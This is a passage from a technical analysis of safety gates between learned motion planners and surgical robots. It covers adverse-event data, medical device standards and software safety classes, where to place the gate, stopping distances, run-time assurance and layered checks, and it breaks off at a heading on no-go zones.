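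Some of these requirements depend on others. The stopping distance, v²/2a, grows with the square of the speed, so braking at 200 mm/s² takes 1 mm from 20 mm/s but 4 mm from 40 mm/s. If the gate lets the tip move at 40 mm/s instead of 20 mm/s, every margin that includes the stopping distance is 3 mm too small. The speed limit therefore needs a backup in the motion stack even though the gate enforces it. If the gate hangs, a tip moving at 20 mm/s travels only another 0.2 mm within the 10 ms limit before braking starts.

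The gate is also a controller, so the analysis should cover its own commands. It can pass a harmful motion, refuse a necessary one, stop too late or keep the robot still for too long. Refusing a motion can be dangerous when the jaws are half closed. If the planner crashed then and its last steps expired, the expiry rule would stop the jaws halfway, leaving a loose clip that could slip off the duct or tear it. The team has to decide in advance whether the jaws should finish closing or reopen, and the gate needs a separate rule for the closing movement.

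### Geometric and anatomical hazards

A gate can check for geometric hazards by using the robot's state and the proposed path to calculate speed, distance to another instrument and deviation from the pivot. With a map of the no-go zones, it can also calculate how close the tip will come to each one. Anatomical hazards depend on what the tissue is, which the gate cannot determine from the robot's state and the path.

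A no-go zone around the main bile duct protects it only if a person or software has correctly identified the duct on the map. If the labels of the main bile duct and the cystic duct are swapped, the gate will protect the cystic duct and let the robot clip the main bile duct. The gate would still pass a test of its geometry, because its calculations are correct.

The zone also needs a margin. In the running example, breathing can shift the duct by 2.4 mm before the robot acts on a new image, and braking takes another 1 mm. If the map is accurate to 2 mm, the margin has to be 5.4 mm. Since the cystic duct runs into the main bile duct, this margin covers at least the last 5.4 mm of the cystic duct, and more if the two run side by side. If the surgeon wants to place the clip there, the gate will block the plan even though it is correct.

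The table therefore divides control of the anatomical hazard between the surgeon and the gate. The surgeon identifies the duct and marks the site, and the gate lets the jaws close only near the mark. But tracking software has to keep the mark on the tissue as it moves. If the tracker jumps to the neighbouring duct, the gate will permit a clip in the wrong place. The tracker is therefore part of the protection and needs as much scrutiny as the gate.

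Surgeons also misidentify anatomy. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* cites a report to the FDA in which a surgeon cut an artery after misidentifying the anatomy, and the patient died. In such a case, a robot that carries out every command perfectly would not protect the patient, and neither would a gate that relies on the surgeon's mark.

### Injuries with teleoperated robots

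The FDA collects reports of suspected device problems in a public database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) examined the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The researchers extracted 10,624 reports by keyword, classified the free text with software and reviewed the results manually. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007, deaths and injuries together averaged 83.4 per 100,000 procedures, with no clear trend. This rate covers reported events during robotic operations, whether or not the robot caused them.

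Alemzadeh and colleagues grouped the malfunctions by type. The categories overlap, and the last column adds an assessment of what each category means for a gate.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Relevance to a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | None; the cause is mechanical |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | Little; a gate can block the current but cannot repair insulation |
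| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | Some, though a broken part was involved in 400 reports |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | They show what an unplanned stop can lead to |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | The planner loses its input, so the gate must refuse |

Unintended operation, which includes movements that started without a command or could not be stopped, seems closest to what a gate should prevent. Its share is 10.1% in the study's results but 8.6% in its abstract. However, many of these reports concern broken cables, tubes or wires. In those cases, a gate that checks proposed motions would have passed the command, and the fault would have occurred after the gate.

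The figures on system errors are a reason not to make the gate too strict. Teams converted to a non-robotic technique after 61.6% of the reported system errors and rescheduled the procedure after 24.8%. The robot often could not recover from these errors, whereas a gate's pause may last only seconds. Even so, a gate that stops often and is hard to restart could lead to some of the same conversions.

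The data have serious weaknesses. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and many events never reach the database. The total rate rose from about 550 reports per 100,000 procedures in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of deaths and injuries stayed flat. Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that the manufacturer changed its reporting practice in 2012 and that media attention grew. For most of the deaths, the reports contain little or no information about the cause.

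*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, still describes this analysis as the most comprehensive source of adverse event data. Newer figures cover less. The study that cites the severed artery uses 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 2,084, or 46%, involved harm. It is misleading to compare this with the 14% of older reports that involved death or injury, because the newer set was used to train a text classifier and does not measure harm per operation. For hip replacement robots, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery.

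A study that follows every operation can measure how often problems occur. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance, another teleoperated robot. It reports malfunctions in 3.4% of them, collisions in 7.8%, and one severe bladder injury that the robot probably caused. The collisions are the most useful result for a gate. A planner that controls one instrument and receives only the endoscope image has no information about arms outside the body, so the gate or the motion stack needs the position of every arm.

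These data cannot be used to estimate how often a learned planner would propose a harmful motion. In teleoperation, a surgeon produces each movement and corrects it by eye, so the reports describe only what remains after that correction. They also lack the records needed to examine a planner, such as the image it used, the motion it proposed and the gate's response. The category of unintended operation no longer fits either, because it covers movements made without the surgeon's command, and a planner produces every movement without a direct command. An autonomous system's log therefore has to record what the surgeon authorised, so that reviewers can later determine whether a movement was intended.

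### Which editions apply

Most of the standards below predate learned planners. The two documents with TR in their names are technical reports, which give guidance but no binding requirements.

| Document | Current text | Revision or successor | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | | risk management |
| IEC 60601-1 | 2005, amended 2012 and 2020 | | all medical electrical equipment |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | 2019, amended 2023 | draft at committee vote in 2026 | surgical robots |
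| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | 2017 | | equipment with a degree of autonomy |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | ISO/IEC TS 22440, in draft | AI and safety functions |
| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | second edition, in draft | medical software |

### Single faults and surgical robots

IEC 60601-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) general standard for medical electrical equipment, treats a robot with software as a programmable electrical medical system. The manufacturer must follow a documented development process and choose an architecture that reduces risk, for instance by adding redundancy or separating functions. The equipment must also remain safe when one protective measure has failed or one abnormal condition is present (a single fault condition).

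Whether a robot with a learned planner passes the single-fault test depends on what counts as the fault. If the fault is a harmful proposal, a working gate is enough to keep the patient safe. If the fault is the gate's failure, a robot with only a gate fails the test, because a harmful proposal could arrive while the gate is down. It makes more sense to count the gate's failure as the fault and treat harmful proposals as a normal condition, because a policy that heads for the wrong duct in 1 of 200 clips does so even when every component is working. Every serious hazard therefore needs a second barrier that works without the gate, such as the speed limit in the motion stack or a control that the surgeon has to hold.

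A failure of either barrier must also be detected before the other one fails. A gate that no longer rejects harmful proposals looks normal as long as the planner makes none. One remedy is to send the gate a harmful test proposal before each operation, with the motors off, and to start only if the gate rejects it.

IEC's standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77 (part 2-77 of *Medical electrical equipment*, 2019), adds two requirements on essential performance, the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. No such risk may arise if information essential to the surgery or control of the instrument's motion degrades. A frozen endoscope image falls under the information requirement, as does a late image if the robot has a planner. Jerky motion from badly joined chunks would fall under the motion control requirement.

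IEC 80601-2-77 also defines a protective stop, which ends motion to control a risk but leaves the system able to resume. A person or the software can trigger it, and it can switch off the energy to the instrument at the same time. The protective stop is close to what a gate needs, and CRTK's PAUSED state is one way to implement it. One annex lists how the protective stop differs from an emergency stop, and another gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances.

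The standard also sets conditions for any functional connection between the robot and other equipment, medical or not. The manufacturer must consider these conditions in its single-fault analysis. They would apply to a planner's GPU workstation that sends motions to the robot, so the analysis must cover a broken or overloaded link. The instructions for use must explain how to remove the instruments from the patient quickly and safely, so the gate must never block the surgeon from withdrawing an instrument, whatever state the gate is in.

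No clause heading in IEC 80601-2-77 concerns learned software. Its introduction records the committee's consensus that the equipment only assists and that the surgeon keeps some control or supervision. The committee avoided the word "robot", partly because regulators felt it implied that the machine performed the surgery. The scope of the draft revision, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), adds a note that other medical equipment can be used with the robot for planning and visualisation during surgery. The note probably refers to tools that help a surgeon plan rather than software that proposes motion.

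### Autonomy and AI in safety functions

The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 helps manufacturers apply the general standard to equipment with a degree of autonomy. According to IEC (2017), it covers risk management, usability engineering, basic safety and essential performance. It is useful for recording which functions belong to the planner and which to the surgeon. BSI, the British standards body, says the report is not suitable as a basis for test procedures, so a manufacturer can't cite it as proof that a gate works.

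ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the relation between a planner and a gate more directly. It covers the use of AI inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the development of safety functions. A gate that checks speed, age and distance with ordinary code is a conventional safety function around an AI-controlled robot. If the gate uses a neural network to recognise the bile duct or track the surgeon's mark, the safety function also contains AI, and the team has to justify relying on that network to prevent harm. Classical functional safety methods help little here because they assume a specification against which engineers can check the code.

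A team can reduce the problem by keeping the network that recognises anatomy separate from the conventional limits and allowing it only to add refusals. An error in the network may then interrupt the operation but cannot override those limits. However, a missed refusal is still dangerous if no other barrier protects the main bile duct.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part still covers the case of a conventional safety function around AI, and a further ISO/IEC description adds details on machine learning and how security threats affect safety. The examples were a committee draft in 2026, with comments due by 11 April, according to the listing of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, part 3. Until the requirements part appears, a manufacturer can use TR 5469 to structure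 its argument but cannot claim conformity with it.

### Software classes and segregation

IEC 62304, published in consolidated form as IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), defines how a manufacturer must develop and maintain medical software. The amount of work depends on the safety class. LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, summarises the classes by the worst possible result of a failure:

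- Class A: no injury or damage to health
- Class B: injury, but not serious injury
- Class C: death or serious injury

For class A, the manufacturer must document the software requirements and run system tests, but need not document the architecture. Class B adds the architecture and tests of the individual units and their integration, and class C adds a detailed design for every unit. A detailed design is easy to write for a speed check but means little for a network with 53 million learned parameters. In classes B and C, the manufacturer must also specify what it needs from outside software, such as the graphics driver or the machine learning library, and review that software's known faults. These demands make a lower class attractive for the planner. The class governs only the development process, so a class C planner need not be more accurate than a class A planner.

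If the planner and the gate belong to the same software system, both start with the class of the whole system. To give the planner a lower class, the manufacturer must explain how it segregates the two. A planner fault must not be able to stop the gate, change its data or take its computing time. Separate processors without shared resources are the clearest solution, but the standard accepts other means if the manufacturer shows that they work. The segregation also has to cover data, because a gate on its own processor still depends on the planner if it uses the planner's timestamps or its labelled map of the ducts without checking them.

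When setting the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the probability of software failure is 1. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical devices, many manufacturers overlook that this assumption applies only to the classification. In the risk analysis, a manufacturer may use a lower probability if it has evidence for one. For a learned planner, this evidence comes from tests on a limited set of patients or tissue, and a new patient, endoscope or version of the network can invalidate it.

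Since the 2015 amendment, the classification may consider protective measures outside the software. CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the European publication of the amendment, calls the change a risk-based approach. To classify the planner in the clip example, the team assumes that it fails in every way the hazard analysis has found, considers the measures outside it, and determines the class from the worst harm that remains an unacceptable risk. Suppose the surgeon marks the site, and the gate and the motion stack are segregated from the planner.

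| Assumed planner failure | Measure outside the planner | Remaining harm if the measure works |
|---|---|---|
| Motion at 50 mm/s | Speed limits in the gate and motion stack | None |
| Jaws closing on the main bile duct | The gate refuses to close them more than 3 mm from the mark | None, if the mark follows the cystic duct |
| Slow rubbing against the liver | Force limit in the motion stack | A small tear |
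| Clip across only part of the cystic duct | The surgeon inspects the clip before cutting | None, if the surgeon notices |

Without these measures, the planner is in class C because a clip on the main bile duct is a serious injury. With them, the class depends mainly on the partial clip. The gate allows this clip because it lies within 3 mm of the mark. If the surgeon then cuts the duct, bile can leak into the abdomen and the patient may need another operation. If the manufacturer can show that inspection reduces this risk to an acceptable level, the small tear is the worst remaining harm and the planner can move to class B. Otherwise it stays in class C. Class A would require the risk from the tear to be acceptable too.

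With the invented probabilities from the start of the analysis, but a planner failure rate of 1 instead of 1 in 200, a gate and surgeon who together miss 1 in 50 errors would allow an injury in 1.6% of clips. To return to 1 injury in 12,500 clips, they could miss only 1 error in 10,000. No real planner fails every time, but as the planner improves, the surgeon may miss a larger share of its errors, because people tend to pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. If the gate is designed for a planner that always fails, its requirements also stay the same when the team retrains the policy.

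The gate and the software that tracks the surgeon's mark both belong in class C, since a failure in either could let through a motion that causes serious injury. If the planner chooses the duct and the surgeon only approves the choice, the gate has no independent mark to compare with the plan. The surgeon's approval is then the only safeguard against choosing the wrong duct, so it is hard to justify classifying the planner below C.

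The planned second edition of IEC 62304 could make this effort less worthwhile. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, and level II covers the former classes B and C. A planner that moved from C to B would then be at the same level as the gate, and only a move to the equivalent of class A would reduce the requirements. But the Johner Institute reports that a German committee is discussing how manufacturers could in effect keep the distinction between B and C within level II.

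Sources disagree about the timetable. Critical Software, an engineering company, states that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and expects publication in 2027. The Johner Institute gave a more detailed account in July 2026, writing that the committee was still preparing a second committee draft after nearly 1,500 comments on the first, and that publication might slip to 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out that a manufacturer cannot use the draft in place of the published edition to claim conformity, so for now a team has to classify its planner and gate under the 2015 text.

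## Choosing where the gate sits

The gate's location largely determines whether a planner fault can disable it, and so whether the planner can move to a lower safety class. Engineers can put the gate inside the planner service, in a server between the planner and the robot, at the setpoint input of the motion stack, or on an independent safety processor that can cut power to the motors. The table compares these positions for the clip example, with illustrative reaction times.

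| Position | Information available | Reaction time | Failures shared with the planner | What can change a command after the check | Software in class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner service | Images, the whole chunk, the network's internal values | Up to 310 ms | Crashes, graphics driver, clock, often training data | The link, the server and the motion stack | The whole planner service and its libraries |
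| Server | The whole chunk, joint readings, a map of the anatomy | About 50 ms | Wrong timestamps or maps; the operating system if both share a computer | Trajectory smoothing, pivot control, joint control | The server program, its operating system and messaging library |
| Setpoint input | The next setpoint and fresh joint readings | 1 ms | Wrong maps, if it uses them | Joint control and motor electronics | A small addition to a motion stack that is already in class C |
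| Safety processor | Its own joint sensors | About 31 ms, including the brakes | Almost none | Nothing, because it measures the actual motion | One small program on its own hardware |

### What each position offers

A gate inside the planner service has the most information. It can compare a plan with the image used to produce it and request another plan before anything reaches the robot. But it also fails when the planner fails. If the graphics driver hangs, the check hangs too, and the robot finishes its last chunk of motion unsupervised.

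The planner and the gate can also share errors that involve no crash. *SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) runs a safety filter in the same loop as a surgical policy. The filter predicts how the robot will respond to a command, using a small neural network trained on the same demonstrations as the policy. If those demonstrations contain a systematic error, for instance in the position of the instrument tip, both networks can learn it. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the robot close to the recorded states and allowing for the measured prediction error. They report almost no violations of no-go zones in simulation and on a dVRK. However, the zones were fixed spheres and cylinders, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform with a wrong map or a stalled computer.

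A gate in a server, as on the Dresden platform, still receives the whole chunk and can combine it with joint readings and a map of the anatomy. It keeps running after a planner crash if the two are on separate computers. The team can also revise its checks for a new operation without touching the code that drives the motors. However, a general-purpose operating system can delay a check by tens of milliseconds, and the motion stack brakes after 10 ms without a message from the gate. Sending the messages from a separate thread could prevent this unwanted braking, but that thread might keep sending them after the checking thread had hung.

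A check at the setpoint input runs in every cycle and has a guaranteed deadline. However, in any stream of direct setpoints, a single setpoint gives almost no information about where the instrument is heading. The server can provide this context by forwarding the approved chunk, but each map or tracker that the check then uses adds code to a loop that must finish within a millisecond.

An independent safety processor reads its own joint sensors, so it can catch a runaway motion whatever the cause, including an error in the motion stack. However, it has no information about the plan, and it responds by cutting motor power. The robot then cannot reopen the jaws or withdraw the instrument, so the surgical team has to free the patient by hand. The processor's limits therefore have to be wide enough that normal operation never reaches them.

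### Stopping distance

When something goes wrong, the tip keeps moving at speed v during the gate's reaction time t and then brakes at the rate a:

s = v·t + v²/(2a)

A tool moving at 20 mm/s and braking at 200 mm/s² travels 1.0 mm before it stops. It travels another 0.02 mm if the gate takes 1 ms to react, or another 1.0 mm if the gate takes 50 ms.

| Position | Reaction time | Travel before braking | Braking | Total |
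|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint input | 1 ms | 0.02 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.02 mm |
| Safety processor | 31 ms | 0.62 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.62 mm |
| Server | 50 ms | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Planner service | up to 310 ms | 6.2 mm | 1.0 mm | 7.2 mm |

The figure for the planner service assumes that the gate checks each chunk once, as it leaves the service. If a problem arises just after a check, the gate doesn't catch it until the next check 300 ms later, and the reply takes another 10 ms to reach the robot. For the safety processor, the table assumes that the brakes take 30 ms to grip and then slow the arm at the usual rate.

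Cutting the reaction time from 50 ms to 5 ms saves 0.9 mm of travel, but cutting it further to 1 ms saves only another 0.08 mm. The main benefit of the setpoint position is therefore its guaranteed deadline, since without one, a gate that usually reacts in 5 ms could occasionally take 100 ms. The no-go zones also depend on reaction time. The 5.4 mm margin around the main bile duct covers braking but not the gate's reaction time. With a 50 ms gate, the margin must be 6.4 mm, which puts another millimetre of the cystic duct out of the clip applier's reach.

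These totals assume that the robot brakes as soon as the gate orders a stop. With a profiler like the one in Dresden, if the gate only stops sending new targets, the tip still travels the remaining 6 mm to the last target. If the gate instead sends the tip's current position as the new target, the tip overshoots by 2.0 mm and then comes back. A server gate therefore needs a separate stop command that bypasses the profiler, and the team should measure the stopping distance at the instrument tip.

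### Between the check and the motor

In Dresden, the profiler and the pivot controller both alter motions that the gate has already approved, so a fault in either could turn a safe action into a harmful one. A queue that repeats an old step, or a software update that changes the units, could do the same. Research on the Raven II robot has shown that a check does not protect against commands that are altered after it.

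An approved motion can also become unsafe even if the command does not change. In the running example, the robot uses an approved chunk for up to 300 ms, and breathing could shift the duct by 1.5 mm in that time.

One remedy is to attach an integrity code, a short number calculated from the chunk's contents, to each approved chunk. The motion stack recalculates the code on arrival, and a mismatch reveals accidental changes on the link and, if the calculation uses a secret key, deliberate ones too. But the code cannot protect the motion beyond the profiler, because the profiler has to change the numbers.

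Beyond that point, the gate has to compare the measured position of the tip with the approved path. It can measure the distance to the nearest point on the path, with a tolerance of perhaps 1 mm, and monitor the lag separately. The no-go zones then have to be extended by that millimetre as well. Comparing the tip's position with the point due at that moment would not work with a Dresden-style profiler, because the tip is normally 6 mm behind, and a tolerance that wide would exceed the entire margin around the main bile duct.

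### Simplex and run-time assurance

Aircraft engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a complex controller may fly better than a simple one but be too complicated to verify. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller stands by and takes over when the complex one misbehaves. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and cite a 2001 article by Lui Sha for its use in aerospace. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combination has the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

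Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. The system lets a fast program that might contain errors rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any item. A verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

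Determining whether a control command is correct is hard, so Simplex checks the command's consequences. It rejects a command if the resulting state might leave the stability margin, the region in which the simple controller can still keep the system stable, and accepts other commands without proof that they are correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

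Simplex works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it functions correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. A gate inside the planner service violates the first two conditions as soon as the service hangs. Sha also suggests putting the simple, verified part on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, to protect it from operating system faults. This supports placing the gate in separate electronics at the setpoint input or on an independent processor.

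ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, turns the idea into a design method called run-time assurance, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The complex function needs no conventional proof of reliability, but four parts around it do:

- The input manager checks incoming data for invalid or inconsistent values.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour.
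- The recovery function supplies a safe alternative.
- The switch passes on the output of exactly one source at a time.

Nagarajan and colleagues add that these parts need the assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. Likewise, the gate in the clip example belongs in class C even if the planner does not.

The ASTM method sets predefined bounds that the system must never cross, and a trigger threshold inside them that starts the recovery early enough to prevent a crossing. In the clip example, the bound could lie 4.4 mm from the mapped position of the main bile duct, to allow for 2.4 mm of breathing motion and 2 mm of map error. The threshold would then lie at about 5.4 mm for a gate at the setpoint input and 6.4 mm for one in the server. If the tip comes closer than 4.4 mm, the protection has failed, even if every part reacted as designed.

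ASTM also defines where the protection applies. Let D_RF be the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and D_M the set in which at least one monitor detects misbehaviour. The protected range is their overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

The designer has to keep the system within this range, so detecting a problem is not enough if there is no way to recover.

### Why surgery often lacks a safe fallback

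An aircraft usually has a safe alternative. The ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which ASTM uses as an example, takes control from the pilot when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Sha mentions a similar problem in a medical device, a painkiller pump that patients operate with a button. If a patient presses the button too often, the pump can withhold the next dose.

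Stopping is a reasonable fallback while the clip applier moves through free space, but not once the jaws are half closed around the duct, and withdrawing the instrument then could tear the duct. Even an instrument that only holds tissue can injure it by staying still, because breathing keeps moving the tissue. By ASTM's definition, such a moment lies outside the protected range however good the monitor is, so the planner should not control it. The team could make closing the jaws a fixed routine in the motion stack, which the gate would start only when all its conditions hold. The planner would then control only the approach, where the robot can safely stop.

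Although ASTM allows a human, most obviously the surgeon, to serve as the recovery function, the robot has to stop by itself before the surgeon can decide how to continue. If the surgeon needed one second to notice a problem and take over, the tip could travel 20 mm in that time.

Run-time assurance also assumes that engineers can define the limits in advance and check the data behind them. An input manager can detect a missing value or an impossible jump, but a map with the two ducts swapped would pass both tests. Sha's rule of accepting commands by default is risky in surgery because a robot can remain stable while clipping the main bile duct. For irreversible steps such as cutting, the gate should require positive evidence that the site is right.

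### A network that controls only the timing

Designers can also reduce the number of errors a gate has to catch by giving the network less to control. *Gesture Recognition and Control for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Assistant Surgeons* (De Rossi, 2020) describes a robot arm that assists a surgeon controlling a da Vinci instrument. In the test task, the surgeon picks up a coloured ring and holds it out, and the assistant arm takes it and delivers it to the matching target.

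A neural network uses the endoscope images and the positions of both arms to recognise which of eight actions is under way. A deterministic supervisor, a program with a fixed sequence of steps, uses this information only to time the next step. The supervisor itself sets the goal position and commands the arm to grasp. A predictive controller then calculates the velocities that bring the arm closest to the goal over a short period without exceeding its limits.

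The network also outputs a confidence α between 0 and 1, which limits the arm's speed:

|u| ≤ α · u_max

When the network's confidence is low, the arm slows down. Because α cannot exceed 1, a faulty network can never raise the speed above the fixed maximum, u_max. But it can still assign high confidence to the wrong step and send the arm into it at full speed. Its timing can also be off. For one typical user in public recordings of robotic suturing, De Rossi found that the predicted start and end of actions were off by about 0.2 seconds on average and 0.56 seconds at most. At 20 mm/s, the clip applier would travel 11 mm in 0.56 seconds, so a supervisor for clipping would have to check the tip's position as well as the network's signal before closing the jaws.

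The predictive controller surrounds each instrument with a virtual capsule and keeps the capsules a minimum distance apart. In a physical test, De Rossi sent two of the real arms to the same target, and they stopped at that distance. The setup had no trocars and the only obstacles were other instruments, so the test doesn't show whether the controller can avoid anatomy.

A design can easily come to rely on a safe exit, as De Rossi's does. If the planned detour around several obstacles would lead into one of them, the controller withdraws the instrument towards the trocar, a motion De Rossi describes as always free of collisions. This is a fair assumption for an empty instrument, because the shaft retreats through space it already occupies, but it no longer holds once the jaws have closed around a duct.

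The controller generates the motion within its limits, so there is no separate proposal for a gate to check. But this puts the optimisation software in class C, and the team has to write down every step and goal in advance. That is feasible for placing a clip but much harder for dissection, where the path depends on the tissue uncovered along the way. Policies that output whole trajectories still need a gate.

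### Dividing the gate into layers

No single position combines knowledge of the plan, a guaranteed deadline and independence from the motion stack. A robot for use on patients should therefore divide the work between three layers:

| Layer | Checks in the clip example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The whole path against the no-go zones, the order of steps, the surgeon's mark, the model version | Refuse the chunk |
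| Setpoint input | Expiry of each step, speed above 20 mm/s, distance from the approved path | Brake at 200 mm/s² |
| Safety processor | Speed above 30 mm/s, loss of the signal from the motion stack | Remove motor power and apply the brakes |

The motion stack's own speed limit of 25 mm/s lies between the last two layers. The rule about 10 ms without a message now applies to the setpoint layer, which can meet it easily. The server may take longer because the expiry time limits how long an approved chunk can run. The planner service can have its own checks to avoid proposals that the gate would reject, but the safety argument should not depend on them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an aviation precedent for using several layers, in which a machine-learning autopilot has a recovery function around it and the pilot as a second fallback.

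The layers should check different things, as they do in the table, because repeating a check on a second computer adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose two layers each miss 1 harmful motion in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same motion only once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same software library or the same wrong map, the figure rises to about 1 in 900. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo summarises the article's conclusion as a preference for a simple, reliable core over diversity for its own sake. Where the server and the setpoint layer share a limit, both should read it from one controlled file so that an update can't change it in only one of them.

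Conflicts between the layers are a more serious problem. One layer might stop the arm while another slows it or begins to withdraw it. ASTM requires an arbitrator when commands from several monitors can conflict, but Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration as a subject for further research. A simple rule avoids most conflicts during the approach. Each layer may only slow or stop the planner's motion, and the strictest response applies. A stop should also last until the surgeon releases it, because a robot that repeatedly stops and restarts near a limit would jerk the tissue. Applying this rule while the jaws are half closed would be dangerous, which is another reason to keep the closing routine separate.

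More layers also cause more false alarms. If each of the three layers wrongly stops the robot in 1 of 100 clips, about 3 of 100 clips will have a false stop. Wider limits in the outer layers reduce false stops but lengthen the stopping distance. At 30 mm/s, the tip travels 3.2 mm before the safety processor stops it, but the margin around the main bile duct leaves only 1 mm for stopping. The team can widen the margin to 7.6 mm, but that may leave too little of the cystic duct for the clip. Without the wider margin, the processor limits the injury from a runaway arm but cannot keep the tip out of the no-go zone.

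The layered design also takes more work. All three layers belong in class C, and the team has to test what happens when one or more of them fail. Each layer can be either working or failed, so there are eight combinations for every hazard. But the team can then retrain the planner or revise the anatomical checks without changing the two lower layers. A laboratory that works on dead tissue probably needs only a gate at the setpoint input and an emergency stop. For a clinical robot, the layers add less work than it seems, because commercial motion stacks like the one Hourtash describes already have redundant sensors and can cut motor power.

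## Checking the proposed motion

The simplest checks on a proposed motion need only the numbers in the message. Others need the robot's geometry, a map of the anatomy or a prediction of how the robot will move. The simple checks should run first because they take microseconds and reject malformed proposals before more complicated code handles them.

### Fixed limits

A workspace limit is a region that the tip may not leave. In the clip example, it could be a sphere with a radius of 30 mm around the surgeon's mark. The main bile duct lies inside that sphere, so the limit does not protect it. But the limit does catch gross errors, such as a position in the wrong units or coordinate frame.

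The gate can calculate speed and acceleration from the spacing of the steps in a chunk. If the steps are 50 ms apart, the speed limit of 20 mm/s allows at most 1 mm between steps. An acceleration limit of 200 mm/s² allows each displacement to differ from the previous one by at most 0.5 mm. Small errors in the network's output can push the calculated acceleration over this limit. If the positions alternate 0.2 mm to either side of a straight line, the calculated acceleration is 320 mm/s², although the motion is harmless. The gate should therefore apply the limit to the smoothed trajectory that the robot will follow.

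When a proposed motion is too fast, capping the speed of each axis separately can take the tip off the planned path. Suppose the planner proposes 30 mm/s along one axis and 10 mm/s along another. If the gate caps each axis at 20 mm/s, the motion's angle to the first axis changes from 18 to 27 degrees. If the gate instead scales both speeds by the same factor, the direction stays the same. For a whole chunk, the equivalent is to keep all the positions and increase the time between them.

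Force is harder to check in advance because it depends on the tissue as well as the path. The gate could estimate it with a spring model. If the tissue resists with 0.5 N per millimetre, a tool that ends 3 mm below the surface would press with 1.5 N. Since both the stiffness and the position of the surface are uncertain, the gate can use this estimate only to reject clearly excessive proposals. Protection against excessive force still has to come from the force limit in the motion stack.

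### The pivot and the shaft

A proposal can also conflict with the remote centre of motion. If the pivot is at c, the tip at p, and s is a unit vector along the shaft, the shaft's axis misses the pivot by

e = |(c − p) × s|

With the tip 100 mm inside the patient, an error of 2 degrees in the proposed direction makes the shaft miss the pivot by 3.5 mm and push the abdominal wall aside by the same distance. For a straight instrument, the tip's position determines the shaft's direction, so the planner should send only the position, the roll and the jaw command. Any further orientation could only contradict the position. For an instrument with a wrist, the gate has to calculate the shaft's direction from the tip's pose and the wrist joints.

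*Integrated Planning and Control of Robotic Surgical Instruments for Tasks Autonomy* (Zhong and Liu, 2022) traces work on planning under this constraint back to at least 1996, when Funda and colleagues computed the best motion for a laparoscope. Most of the later motion planners it reviews used instruments without a wrist. Zhong and Liu also point out that surgical tasks can require the tip to turn about 180 degrees within a small space. The gate therefore needs to check the orientations between steps as well as the positions.

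The gate needs to limit the shaft's turning rate as well as the tip speed, because the arm outside the body can move much faster than the tip. If the tip is 20 mm inside the incision, where the shaft pivots, and moves sideways at 20 mm/s, the shaft turns at 1 radian per second. A flange 200 mm outside the incision then moves at 200 mm/s and could hit another arm or an assistant.

The shaft can also injure tissue that the tip avoids. When the tip moves 10 mm sideways around an obstacle, the middle of the inserted shaft moves only 5 mm. A distance check should treat the instrument as a capsule, as De Rossi's controller does, rather than as a point at the tip.

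### No-go zones and virtual fixtures

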